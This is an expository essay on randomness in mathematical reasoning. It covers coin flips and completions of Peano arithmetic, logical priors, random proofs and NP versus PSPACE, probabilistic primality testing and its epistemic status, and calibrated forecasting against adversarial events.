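The chance of success is zero for the infinite task, and it soon becomes tiny even for a bounded reasoner, which answers only finitely many questions. Bienvenu and Porter show this with a finite version of the argument, which they develop from proofs by Levin and Frank Stephan.

For any randomised reasoner, we can design a program P and ask the reasoner 2^21 questions, about two million, of the form "does P output 0 or 1 on input i?". If P outputs nothing on an input, either answer is acceptable. P simulates the reasoner on all sequences of flips. It waits until runs with a total probability of at least 1/2^20 have answered every question without contradicting any output P has given so far. P then chooses an input it has not yet given an output for, and outputs the opposite of the more probable answer among these runs. This eliminates runs with a total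 probability of at least 1/2^21, and P starts waiting again.

P can do this at most 2^21 times before no probability is left, so it has enough inputs. When P is finally left waiting forever, fewer than one in 2^20 of the runs have survived, so the reasoner has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering all the questions acceptably. For any smaller chance, we can calculate in advance how many questions are needed. Bienvenu and Porter call problems with this property "deep".

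Let u be a universal program, which can imitate any other, and suppose we want acceptable answers about its output on all 2^n inputs of n bits. We are much more likely to succeed by guessing how many of the inputs make u halt, a single number between 0 and 2^n, than by guessing every answer separately. As with Chaitin's 1974 axiom, a correct count lets us find the inputs that make u halt, so we can record their outputs and fill in the remaining answers with 0. This succeeds whenever the guess is right, which has probability 1/(2^n + 1). Levin proved that no randomised program can do much better, since its chance of success is at most n^4/2^n for large n.

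### Random sequences that know too much

Some sequences of flips would help to complete PA, but together they have probability zero. Stephan showed exactly which sequences these are.

His theorem uses Per Martin-Löf's standard definition of randomness for infinite sequences. A test is a program that lists finite strings of bits at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probability that a sequence of coin flips begins with a string listed at level i must be at most 2^−i. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a listed string at every level, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. Coin flips produce a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1.

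Stephan proved that a program can compute a completion of PA from a Martin-Löf random sequence if and only if some program can use the same sequence to solve the halting problem, which is to decide which programs eventually halt. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a certain universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program. Its binary digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence from which a program can solve the halting problem.

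This gives a second proof that coin flips can't complete PA. The halting problem has one correct solution, which is not computable, so by the 1956 theorem each program has zero probability of obtaining it from coin flips. Since the programs can be listed one by one, these zero probabilities can be added, and the probability that at least one program succeeds is also zero.

The argument depends on the sequence being random. Levin notes that a yes-or-no function is computable from every completion of PA only if it is computable without one. So someone who obtained a completion in another way might learn nothing definite about the halting problem from it.

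### Levin's stronger claim

Kurt Gödel thought that mathematicians might have such a way. In a lecture manuscript from about 1961, published after his death, he suggested that new axioms keep becoming evident to people who reflect on the meaning of the basic concepts, and that a machine could not imitate this. He thought every clear yes-or-no question in mathematics might be solvable as a result. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin argues that no realistic process, mechanical or not, could complete PA.

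The argument uses mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two objects together instead of separately:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

Here K is a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which each program marks its own end. Two copies of the same thousand coin flips share about a thousand bits of information, while two independent sets share almost none. Levin had proved earlier that computation and randomness, alone or together, can't be relied on to increase the information an object contains about a fixed target. Coin flips have only about a 2^−k chance of containing k bits about such a target, which Levin compares to a password.

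Levin's main theorem is that, in every completion of PA, the answers about the universal program u on n-bit inputs share nearly n bits of information with the number of those inputs on which u halts. That number can be written in n + 1 bits. Producing the answers with coin flips is therefore about as hard as guessing the number, which is why guessing it was nearly the best possible method.

We cannot always read the number off from a completion alone, because we may also need to know the exact complexity of its answers, which we cannot get in any usable form from the answers themselves.

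Levin extends the conclusion from coins to all physical processes by assuming the Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of directions are enough to locate another in the physical world. Under the postulate, the two sequences share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. If the postulate is true, no completion of PA exists anywhere in the physical world, including in the future output of mathematicians. Levin admits that the postulate is unprovable and likens it to the physical principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat.

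When Levin presented this work in 2003, the logician Stephen Simpson asked how much of it was new. In *ASL Annual Meeting* (Simpson, 2003), posted to FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, he asked whether the results amounted to two well-known theorems: that coins can complete some theories with no computable completion, and that they can't complete PA. A month later he traced both theorems to Jockusch and Soare's 1972 paper, but credited Levin with bringing out their philosophical significance.

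Simpson had also said that the 99% in Levin's positive example could be 100%, but later withdrew this. In Simpson's version, almost every sequence of flips allows some program to compute a completion, but different sequences may need different programs. In the switch theory, for example, the flips almost certainly produce only finitely many forbidden patterns. A program with the right corrections built in could repair them, but no single program has the right corrections for every sequence. Levin's version uses one fixed method for all sequences, which can be designed to succeed with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1.

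Levin did not subscribe to the list, so the logician Martin Davis posted Levin's reply for him (Davis 2003, *message from Leonid Levin*). Levin agreed that the paper should have cited Jockusch and Soare. But his own results were quantitative, and the theorem about mutual information was not known to follow from the bound on randomised programs. He also repeated that the task was impossible whatever methods were allowed. Simpson objected the same day that this could not be literally true, because the methods might include an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that tells us whether any given program halts. In a further message posted by Davis, Levin insisted that he meant it literally, and joked that even the Oracle at Delphi was allowed, though its claims to inside information deserved some scepticism.

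Simpson's objection is correct about the theorem, which shows that a completion contains certain information but does not show which devices exist. Completing PA is easy with a halting oracle. Only the Independence Postulate excludes the oracle, and Porter (2015), in *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth*, argues that such a strong conclusion "ought not come for free". Porter also points out that some uncomputable sequences are limits of computable procedures, which a physical machine could in principle carry out, and asks why such sequences should be physically unobtainable. The case against coins is much more secure because it does not depend on any postulate.

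### Drawing sentences at random

A reasoner may want probabilities for mathematical sentences instead of a single set of answers. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski proposed to define them by drawing sentences at random. For PA, the procedure starts with the axioms and draws one sentence after another, with shorter sentences more likely. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with PA and everything kept so far, and discards the others. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure ever keeps it.

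Every sentence has a positive chance of coming up at each draw, so it almost certainly comes up eventually. The procedure then keeps it unless PA and the sentences already kept refute it. In the limit, PA and the kept sentences form a completion of PA, which proves or refutes every sentence.

The consistency check is the difficult step. A program can search for a contradiction, but if there is none the search never ends. A halting oracle would solve this problem by determining whether the search halts. Jockusch and Soare's theorem implies that no program, with or without coins, can do the checking well enough to give the procedure even a small chance of producing a completion. With the oracle, coins are unnecessary for completing PA, because we could go through the sentences in alphabetical order and keep each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already kept. The random draws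 only determine how the probability is divided among the completions.

For the same reason, no program can compute the probabilities exactly. If one could, a second program could flip coins to decide the first sentence with the right probability, then the next with the right probability given the first answer, and so on, producing a completion of PA with probability 1. A program can approximate the probabilities by searching longer and longer for contradictions, and the estimates converge, but it can't calculate how long it must search to reach a given accuracy.

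A later prior by Sam Eisenstat, which Demski presented in 2018, avoids the oracle by using a weaker check. It was a response to a problem Demski called trolling. If a computable Bayesian reasoner updates on each newly proved sentence, someone who chooses which theorems to prove next can push its probability for an undecided sentence up and down forever without proving anything false.

Eisenstat's reasoner also imagines a series of random draws, but the draws need only be consistent according to a truth table, which treats a sentence such as "every number is even" as a single unit. This check misses the conflict between that sentence and "3 is not even", but a program can always finish it. The reasoner treats the theorems it sees as the first draws and estimates which sentences are likely to come up later. If a sentence has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each draw, its probability never falls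 below one in a thousand unless the theorems seen so far contradict it by truth table. Its negation has a similar minimum, so the sentence's probability also has a maximum below 1. A troll therefore can't drive the probability of an undecided sentence to 0 or 1.

If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the truth-table check will in time exclude everything that PA refutes. For example, the theorem "if every number is even, then 3 is even" exposes the conflict that the check missed. The reasoner's probabilities then converge to those that Demski's procedure gives for PA with the same rule for drawing sentences. But after any finite number of theorems, its probabilities are still computable, so by Jockusch and Soare's theorem, its imagined series of draws has zero probability of yielding a completion of PA.

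## Can random choices make proofs shorter?

By the conservation theorem, adding random axioms to PA gives a reasoner at most a negligible chance of proving a given sentence that PA doesn't already prove. But a bounded reasoner can't use a proof that is too long to read, so random axioms might still help by making proofs shorter, a possibility Shen raised in the 2006 talk on random axioms. They probably can shorten proofs, perhaps enormously, although the argument depends on an unproved assumption about computation.

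### The cost of removing the coins

Suppose PA proves that at most one in 2^20 of the 100-bit strings lack some property R. A strategy draws a 100-bit string x at random, adds the axiom "x has property R", and takes one page to derive a sentence φ from it. To prove φ without randomness, we can argue by cases, as in the proof of the conservation theorem. But the cases must cover more than 2^80 strings, or about 10^24, and each needs its own page. Each further random bit doubles the length of the proof by cases and adds one bit to the random proof.

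The comparison depends on how we measure a strategy. Bienvenu and colleagues measure it by the length of its longest branch, because a run follows only one branch. The whole tree, with its 2^100 branches, would be as unmanageable as the proof by cases.

Theorem 4 of the 2013 paper by Bienvenu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that there is a better way to remove the coins than listing cases. The theorem, which Shen had sketched in 2011, is that if every random proof strategy can be turned into an ordinary proof with only polynomial growth in length, then NP = PSPACE. Growth is polynomial if the new length is at most some fixed power of the old length, such as its cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory,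 however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, because a program can try all possible certificates one after another in the same memory, and most computer scientists expect PSPACE to be larger.

The proof of the theorem uses quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about variables that can only be true or false. For example, "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" is correct, since y can always be the opposite of x. A program can evaluate any such formula with little memory by trying the values in turn, and every question in PSPACE can be translated into one.

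Long formulas have no obvious short certificate. If 100 "for every" variables alternate with 100 "there is" variables, the obvious certificate is a table with a good reply to each of 2^100 sequences of values. A proof in PA would also work, because a program can check it line by line and, if PA is consistent, false formulas have no proofs. So if every true formula had a PA proof of polynomial length, PSPACE would be in NP. Theorem 4 therefore follows if every true formula has a short random proof.

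### Comparing two polynomials at a random point

The random proofs come from an interactive proof, in which a verifier, Arthur, questions a prover, Merlin. Arthur has only polynomial time, but he can flip coins. Merlin has unlimited computing power and may lie. He sees the coins after they land but can't influence them.

They first translate the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. "There is a y" combines the values at y = 0 and y = 1 by the rule for "or", and "for every x" combines the values at x = 0 and x = 1 by the rule for "and". In the example, "exactly one of x and y is true" means "x or y, but not both", which becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). This equals x when y = 0 and 1 − x when y = 1, so "there is a y" gives

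P(x) = x + (1 − x) − x(1 − x) = x² − x + 1.

The formula is true exactly when P(0) and P(1) are both 1, and they are.

For a formula with hundreds of variables, the same rules define P, but Arthur would need exponential time to work it out. Merlin sends him the coefficients of a polynomial P̄ and claims that P̄ is P. Arthur can easily check that P̄(0) = P̄(1) = 1. To test whether P̄ is P, he picks a random number r and asks Merlin to show that P(r) = P̄(r). They calculate modulo a prime q, keeping only remainders after division by q, so r has q possible values.

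Suppose that q = 101, r = 5 and Merlin has sent the correct polynomial. Then P̄(5) = 21, and he has to show that P(5) = 21. Since 5 has replaced x, this claim has one quantifier fewer than the original formula, and here Arthur can check it alone. The expression is now (5 − 4y)(1 − 5y), which equals 5 at y = 0 and −4 at y = 1, and the rule for "or" gives 5 − 4 + 20 = 21. With a longer formula, Merlin would send a polynomial for the next variable and Arthur would pick another random number. They would continue until no quantifiers were left and Arthur could do the remaining arithmetic.

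The formula "for every x there is a y such that x and y are both true" is false. The rules give P(x) = x, so P(0) = 0 and Merlin has to lie. Suppose he sends the constant polynomial P̄(x) = 1, which passes Arthur's first check. It agrees with P only at r = 1, so for the other 100 values of r, Merlin must defend another false claim.

In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots modulo a prime. A random r therefore fails to distinguish them with probability at most d/q. If d = 100 and q = 101, this is no use. But if q is the prime 2^61 − 1, about 2.3 × 10^18, the probability is at most about 4 in 10^17, and r still takes only 61 bits to write down. Even 10,000 such comparisons have a total error probability below one in a trillion. (The full protocol needs some extra comparisons to keep the degree low.)

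To get a proof strategy, Bienvenu and colleagues turn each comparison into an axiom: "if P(r) = P̄(r), then P and P̄ are equal everywhere". PA proves that this fails for at most d of the q values of r, so a strategy can add it for a random r and count d/q towards its total error probability. The strategy also supplies Merlin's polynomials. If these are correct, the axiom is true for every r, and PA could prove it without random choices by working out P in full, but choosing r at random avoids that long calculation. Every branch then has polynomial length and ends with a proof of the formula. Bienvenu and colleagues assume that the proof system is efficient enough for this, and leave out the technical details.

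The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the same bound to polynomials with several variables. For example, the product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₅₀ + y₅₀) has 2^50 terms when expanded, about 10^15, but computing its value at a random point takes only 50 additions and 49 multiplications. As Lance Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this gives a fast randomised way to check whether a compactly written polynomial is zero everywhere.

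### Is NP equal to PSPACE?

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether NP equals PSPACE. If they are equal, NP also equals coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) lists whether NP equals coNP as unknown. If NP and PSPACE are different, PSPACE is larger than P, the class of questions a program can answer in polynomial time. *A Bisimulation-Invariance-Based Approach to the Separation of Polynomial Complexity Classes* (2026) still treats proving that as a goal.

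In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year, but explains that it provides no technique for separating P from NP.

One argument that NP, coNP and PSPACE are equal is disputed. *Proofs of NP = coNP = PSPACE* (Gordeev and Haeusler, 2023) continues a series of papers, begun in 2019, that tries to compress all proofs in a simple logic to polynomial length. *A Closer Look at Some Recent Proof Compression-Related Claims* (2022) found errors and undefined notions in the earlier papers and concluded that they do not show that NP equals PSPACE.

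Theorem 4 is good evidence that random choices can shorten proofs, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody has proved that NP and PSPACE differ. If they do, then for any polynomial limit on how much a proof's length can grow, some random proofs will exceed it when we remove the random choices.

### Testing whether a number is prime

Programmers often use random choices in a similar way to test whether a large odd number n is prime. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random number b below n and looks for evidence that n is composite. It halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number m, calculates b^m modulo n, and squares the result repeatedly until it reaches b^(n−1). If n is prime, the list of results must end in 1, and any entry just before the first 1 must be n − 1. If the list breaks either rule, n is certainly composite, and b is called a witness.

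For n = 561, we have 560 = 35 × 2^4. Starting from b = 2, the list is 263, 166, 67, 1, 1. The entry before the first 1 is 67 instead of 560, so 2 is a witness. Since 67² leaves remainder 1, 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68. A prime that divides a product divides one of the factors, but 561 is larger than both, so it is not prime.

Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that if n is composite and greater than 4, at least three quarters of the possible values of b are witnesses. So a composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/4^20, which is less than one in a trillion. We can also describe this test as a proof strategy that picks 20 random numbers and adds the axiom "if none of these is a witness, n is prime", which adds at most 1/4^20 to the strategy's probability of error.

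This figure is the error rate of the procedure: it tells us how rarely a given composite number passes. It is not yet the probability that a number that has passed is composite, which also depends on how likely the number was to be composite before the test. Since primes always pass, Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for updating:

odds of composite after passing = odds before × chance that a composite passes.

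Near 10^300, about one number in 690 is prime, so the odds that a randomly chosen number is composite are 689 to 1. A composite passes five rounds of Rabin's test with probability at most 1/1,024. If the probability were that high, a number that passed all five would still have a 40% chance of being composite, since the odds would be 689 to 1,024. After 20 passes, the chance is at most about one in 1.6 billion. Most large composites are much less likely to pass than Rabin's bound allows. But if someone chose the number from a list of products of two primes, it is composite however many rounds it passes.

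It is easy to confuse the probability that a composite number passes k rounds of a primality test with the probability that a number that passes is composite. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* treats 1/4^k as a bound on the second probability, which is correct if the number was at least as likely to be prime as composite beforehand, but not in general. Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) uses Bayes' theorem and recommends saying that a number "is probably a prime" instead of calling it "a probable prime" as if that were a kind of number.

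The starting odds raise another difficulty, because standard probability theory requires a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including whether n is prime. Easwaran replies that mathematicians are often unsure whether a large number is prime, and that this is not irrational. One remedy, proposed by Haim Gaifman, is to apply the laws of probability only to a limited set of sentences, such as those short enough for the reasoner to grasp.

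Randomness brings no exponential saving for primality. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that researchers have known since the mid-1970s that the problem is in NP, so every prime has a short certificate, and that three computer scientists showed in 2002 that it is in P. Gary Miller's original 1976 version of the test also made no random choices. It tried every b up to a certain limit, but Miller had to assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis to prove that this was enough. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, has proved this hypothesis in the form that Miller's test needs. With the best-known version of the limit, 2(ln n)², the test tries about 950,000 values of b for a 300-digit number.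 Trying twenty random values is far quicker but carries a tiny risk of error.

### Does passing the test count as proof?

Mathematicians don't accept twenty passed rounds of a randomised test as a proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason for this, meaning no good reason to do with establishing what is true. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to the FOM mailing list, he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results confirmed this way.

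Fallis mainly argues that any standard strict enough to exclude random tests also excludes proofs that mathematicians accept. For example, requiring certainty would also exclude the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of algebraic structures called groups. That proof is around 10,000 pages long and almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Repeating a random test, however, can make its error rate as small as anyone likes.

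Another standard is that the conclusion must be certain as long as nobody has made a mistake. A random test fails this, because even a perfect calculation can give the wrong answer by chance. But many published proofs leave out steps. Gödel's argument for his second incompleteness theorem relied on a formal proof that he never wrote out, and nobody published a complete version for decades. Fallis also accepts that a high degree of certainty isn't enough to settle the matter. In *Probabilistic proofs*, another message to the list, he says that one must also show that ordinary proofs have no other epistemic benefit that random tests lack.

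Hamami objects that passing the test doesn't let us know that n is prime. If it did, we could deduce, and so know, that the next random b will not be a witness. But our only evidence for that is that a witness is very unlikely, much as a ticket holder's only evidence of losing a lottery is the odds. Most philosophers deny that the ticket holder knows the ticket will lose. This may be a good reason not to say that we know n is prime, but it doesn't count against being 99.9999999% confident of it. A reasoner that works with probabilities can give both claims a high probability.

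Easwaran concedes all of Fallis's points about certainty, but identifies transferability as a benefit that random tests lack. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will be convinced just by considering its steps, without having to trust the author. Long proofs and proofs with routine gaps can be transferable, because an expert can check the steps and fill in the gaps. A random test isn't transferable, because the reader must trust that the author really chose the numbers at random.

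For example, an author could publish the numbers 50, 101, 103 and 256 as evidence that 561 is prime, with correct calculations showing that none of them is a witness, even though 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Four random choices would all miss the witnesses with probability at most 1/256, but that bound doesn't apply if the author searched for four numbers that would pass.

Easwaran points out that if everyone agreed to use one public list of numbers, such as successive digits of π, an author might choose n to suit the list. For example, if a theorem needs only some prime from a large set, the author can search the set for a composite number that happens to pass the test. Readers can repeat the test with their own random numbers. This makes the result reproducible, like that of a good laboratory experiment, but it gives readers new evidence instead of checking the author's.

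A written record of Arthur's conversation with Merlin has the same weakness. In the false example above, P(x) = x. If Merlin knew in advance that Arthur would pick r = 5, he could send P̄(x) = 1 + 81x(x − 1). Modulo 101, this equals 1 at 0 and 1, and 5 at 5, so it passes both of Arthur's checks. The record would look the same whether Merlin had known r in advance or been lucky. Arthur can rule out cheating because he knows he flipped the coins after receiving the polynomial, but a later reader has to take his word for it.

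Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on transferability. Transferability lets a community check results without relying on anyone's authority, but someone working alone would not need it. A bounded reasoner that flips its own coins can therefore rely on the test as long as it remembers how it chose the numbers. If it keeps only the list of numbers, it is in the same position as Easwaran's reader.

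## Must a forecaster flip coins to stay calibrated?

A randomised primality test checks a fact that was settled before the test drew its random numbers, but a forecaster predicts future events, some of which may depend on the forecast. Such events can make any forecaster that doesn't flip coins fail calibration, the usual standard for probability forecasts.

That standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain the benefit with a traveller who lands in a new city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, she can unpack her umbrella whenever the figure exceeds 70%, without studying the forecaster's record. But calibration does not require much insight. Suppose it rains every day in the first half of the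 year and never in the second. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that forecasting 50% every day is then perfectly calibrated, as is forecasting 100% for the first half and 0% for the second.

### An event that depends on its own forecast

Suppose that each morning a traffic service announces the chance of a jam on a bridge. If the forecast is 50% or more, enough drivers stay at home to prevent a jam. If it is lower, everyone drives and there is a jam.

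A forecast of 30% leads to a jam, so it is off by 70 percentage points. Forecasts of 49%, 50% and 80% are off by 51, 50 and 80 points respectively. A large error on a single day is not a fault in itself, because anyone who forecasts 50% is off by 50 points whatever happens. Normally these errors cancel, since the event happens on some of the days with a given forecast and not on others. On the bridge they never cancel. Every day with a 30% forecast has a jam, so the observed frequency is 100% instead of 30%. Every forecast the service uses differs from the observed frequency by at least 50 points.

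The usual measure of total calibration error takes each forecast probability, finds the difference between the number of events that occurred and the number the forecasts implied, and adds up these differences. A hundred forecasts of 30% imply 30 jams, but the bridge jams on all 100 days, which adds 70 to the total. After T days the total is at least T/2, whatever probabilities the service chooses.

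The same construction works against any deterministic forecaster. Anyone who can run its program can compute its forecasts in advance and write down a sequence of events that contradicts all of them, much as the function in the proof about completions of PA differs from every program.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any prior would be calibrated on every sequence, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. In Oakes's example, when the forecast is x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. The chance never equals the forecast, although it can be close, as when a forecast of 51% gives a chance of 49%. Dawid's reply is on the next page of the journal, according to the Statistical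 Laboratory's *Publications*. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, credit Dawid with a more extreme example, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2.

### Randomising between neighbouring forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra discovered that a forecaster who flips coins can be calibrated whatever the weather. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that their report came out in 1991 but they could not publish the paper until 1998, after many journals had rejected it because the result "cannot be true".

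Their theorem assumes that the day's weather does not depend on the forecast actually drawn that day. It may depend on all past forecasts and outcomes, and even on the probabilities with which the forecaster will choose the day's forecast.

Foster and Hart give a simple method. Suppose that 49% and 51% are neighbours on the list of figures a forecaster is willing to announce, and that it has used each 100 times. It rained on 55 of the 49% days, six more than forecast, and on 48 of the 51% days, three fewer than forecast. The forecaster now announces 49% with probability 1/3 and 51% with probability 2/3, so that the two past errors cancel on average: 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 3 = 0.

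To see the effect, take the sum of the squared errors as a score. It is now 6² + 3² = 45. If the forecaster draws 49% and it rains, the error of 6 grows by 0.51, and the score rises to 51.38. The other cases work in the same way:

| Figure drawn | Probability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1/3 | 51.38 | 39.36 |
| 51% | 2/3 | 42.30 | 48.32 |
| Average | | 45.33 | 45.33 |

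The expected score rises by only a third of a point, whether it rains or not. If the forecaster had not randomised, an adversary could have raised the score by more than six points by making it rain after a forecast of 49%, or by more than three by keeping it dry after a forecast of 51%.

If the list runs from 0 to 1, the forecast of 0 can't have been too high and the forecast of 1 can't have been too low. So the list must contain either a figure with an exactly correct record, which the forecaster can use, or two neighbours of which the lower has been too low and the upper too high. In the second case, the forecaster chooses between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their errors.

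For the list 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, this method's average calibration error in the long run is of the order of 1/√N. Foster and Hart prove that a slight variant has a long-run average error of at most 1/(2N), which is half a percentage point for whole percentages. The variant balances each figure's average error per day instead of its total error. (In the example, both versions give the same probabilities, because the forecaster has used the two figures equally often.) No method that uses the same list can guarantee less, because an event with a chance of 0.5% every day is half a point away from both 0% and 1%. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) gives a similar limit for statistical tests in general, showing that a randomised forecaster must keep making its figures more precise to pass them all.

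Foster and Hart suggest calling the method "backcasting", because it only stops the past record from getting much worse and involves no insight into tomorrow's weather.

Flipping coins would not help the traffic service, because the drivers hear the resulting figure. They cause a jam after hearing 49% and prevent one after hearing 51%, however the service arrived at the figure. Arthur had to keep his random number from Merlin until Merlin had committed to a polynomial. A forecaster likewise has to hide its random draw until the outcome can no longer depend on it.

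### The minimax argument

Vovk and Shafer (2005) prove a more general result with hardly any calculation. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, they use John von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that randomised forecasts can pass any given battery of statistical tests. Hart had used the same theorem in 1995 to prove the result about calibration.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker, with a fixed number of days and a finite list of possible forecasts. Suppose that, for each random strategy the rainmaker might use, a forecaster who knew that strategy could keep the expected error below 10 points. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a single random strategy that keeps it below 10 points against every rainmaker. The theorem applies because both players have finitely many options and may choose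 among them at random. Without those conditions, having a good reply to each rainmaker might not guarantee one strategy that works against all of them.

The proof therefore only has to handle a rainmaker whose strategy is known, and this case is easy. The forecaster works out today's chance of rain and rounds it to the nearest of the ten figures 5%, 15%, …, 95%. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 points. Hart calculates that over 1,000 days, chance variation in the weather adds at most another 5 points on average. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, so a million days are enough to bring it down to one point. The proof shows that the forecaster's strategy exists but does not construct it.

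### Forecasting without coins

Vovk and colleagues avoid coins by restricting the tests instead. They imagine a sceptic who treats each forecast as a price and bets against it. A share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Before the forecaster moves, the sceptic announces how many shares, S(p), he will buy at each possible price p, where a negative number means selling. If the forecaster then announces p, the sceptic gains

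S(p) × (y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A sceptic who grows rich in this way has shown that the forecasts are bad.

A sceptic betting on the bridge can buy one share at any price below 1/2 and sell one at any price of 1/2 or more, which wins him at least 1/2 every day. The number of shares he buys at price p, S(p), jumps from 1 to −1 at p = 1/2 without ever being zero, so the forecaster has no safe price.

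If S has to be continuous, the forecaster can always announce a price at which the sceptic cannot gain, whatever the outcome and even if it depends on the forecast. If S is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the sceptic buys nothing. If S is never zero, then by the intermediate value theorem it has the same sign everywhere. If it is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, and the sceptic pays 1 for shares that never pay more than 1. If it is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, and the sceptic sells shares for nothing.

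For example, we can replace the jump at 1/2 with a steep slope, so that the sceptic buys one share at 0.49, sells one at 0.51, and in between buys 100 × (0.5 − p). The safe price is 0.5. If he also buys an extra 0.2 shares at every price, the safe price solves

100 × (0.5 − p) + 0.2 = 0,

which gives p = 0.502. For a more complicated S, the forecaster can test the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1, keep the half that must contain a safe price, and repeat. Ten steps locate it to within a thousandth. (The prices of a logical inductor come from a fixed point of a similar kind, with many sentences and traders at once.)

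Vovk and colleagues get calibration from this through their choice of bets. To test forecasts near 30%, the sceptic opens an account and uses it to buy shares whenever such a forecast is made. The number of shares is 1% of the account's capital when the forecast is exactly 30%, and falls smoothly to zero a short distance away. If events keep happening more often than these forecasts imply, the account grows exponentially. The sceptic uses a second account to sell shares in the same way, and further pairs of accounts to test forecasts near other values.

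Suppose there are 1,000 accounts with equal shares of the starting capital. No account can go into debt, and the forecaster prevents the total from growing, so no account can ever grow more than 1,000-fold. After 100,000 forecasts at or very near 30%, this limits the average excess of events over forecasts to about

ln(1,000)/(0.01 × 100,000) + 0.01 = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The selling account gives the same limit in the other direction.

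The choice of tests matters a lot. If the sceptic only checks whether the forecasts are right on average over all days, the forecaster can satisfy him by announcing 1 whenever the number of events so far is greater than the sum of its past forecasts, and 0 when it is smaller. The total error then never exceeds 1, but the forecasts are useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

### What the continuous tests miss

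The defensive forecasts for the bridge approach 50%. Some are slightly below it and lead to jams, and others are slightly above it and prevent them. If we sort the days into "below 50%" and "50% or more", every day in the first group has a jam and none in the second does. But if we round the forecasts to whole percentages, they eventually all become 50%, with jams on about half the days.

The forecasts are therefore calibrated only in a smoothed sense, which pools the outcomes of nearby forecasts. Sham Kakade and Foster introduced an early version, called weak calibration. Foster and Hart's continuous calibration is stronger, and they show that a deterministic forecaster can always achieve it.

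Smoothing has other advantages, because ordinary calibration error is extremely sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, consider a sequence in which the event happens on exactly half the days. If there are 1,000 days and every forecast is 50%, the total calibration error is zero. If the forecasts change slightly to 50.001%, 50.002% and so on, with no figure repeated, each day forms its own group with an error of about 1/2, and the total rises to about 500.

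Smoothed calibration is enough for a traveller who changes her behaviour gradually as the forecast changes. It may not be enough if she takes an umbrella at 50.01% and leaves it behind at 49.99%. Foster and Hart argue that she loses little by switching gradually instead, because both options are about equally good close to such a threshold. Forecasts stay calibrated in this smoothed sense even if everyone hears them before the outcome, so the traffic service can use this method.

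Coins and smoothing are closely related ways to deal with a jump. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, starts with discontinuous tests and blurs them until they are continuous, so that the deterministic method applies. A random draw then takes the place of the blurring. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster needs to randomise between at most two figures. (Reflective oracles, which have to answer questions about programs that consult them, also resolve borderline cases by answering at random.)

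### How quickly the errors grow

For ordinary calibration, Foster and Vohra's bound on the total error after T days grows like T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains this rate as a compromise between rounding error and chance variation. With m possible forecasts, rounding adds about T/m to the total error, and chance variation adds about √(mT) because it affects each forecast value separately. For a billion days, the best choice is about 1,000 forecast values, and each source then contributes about a million.

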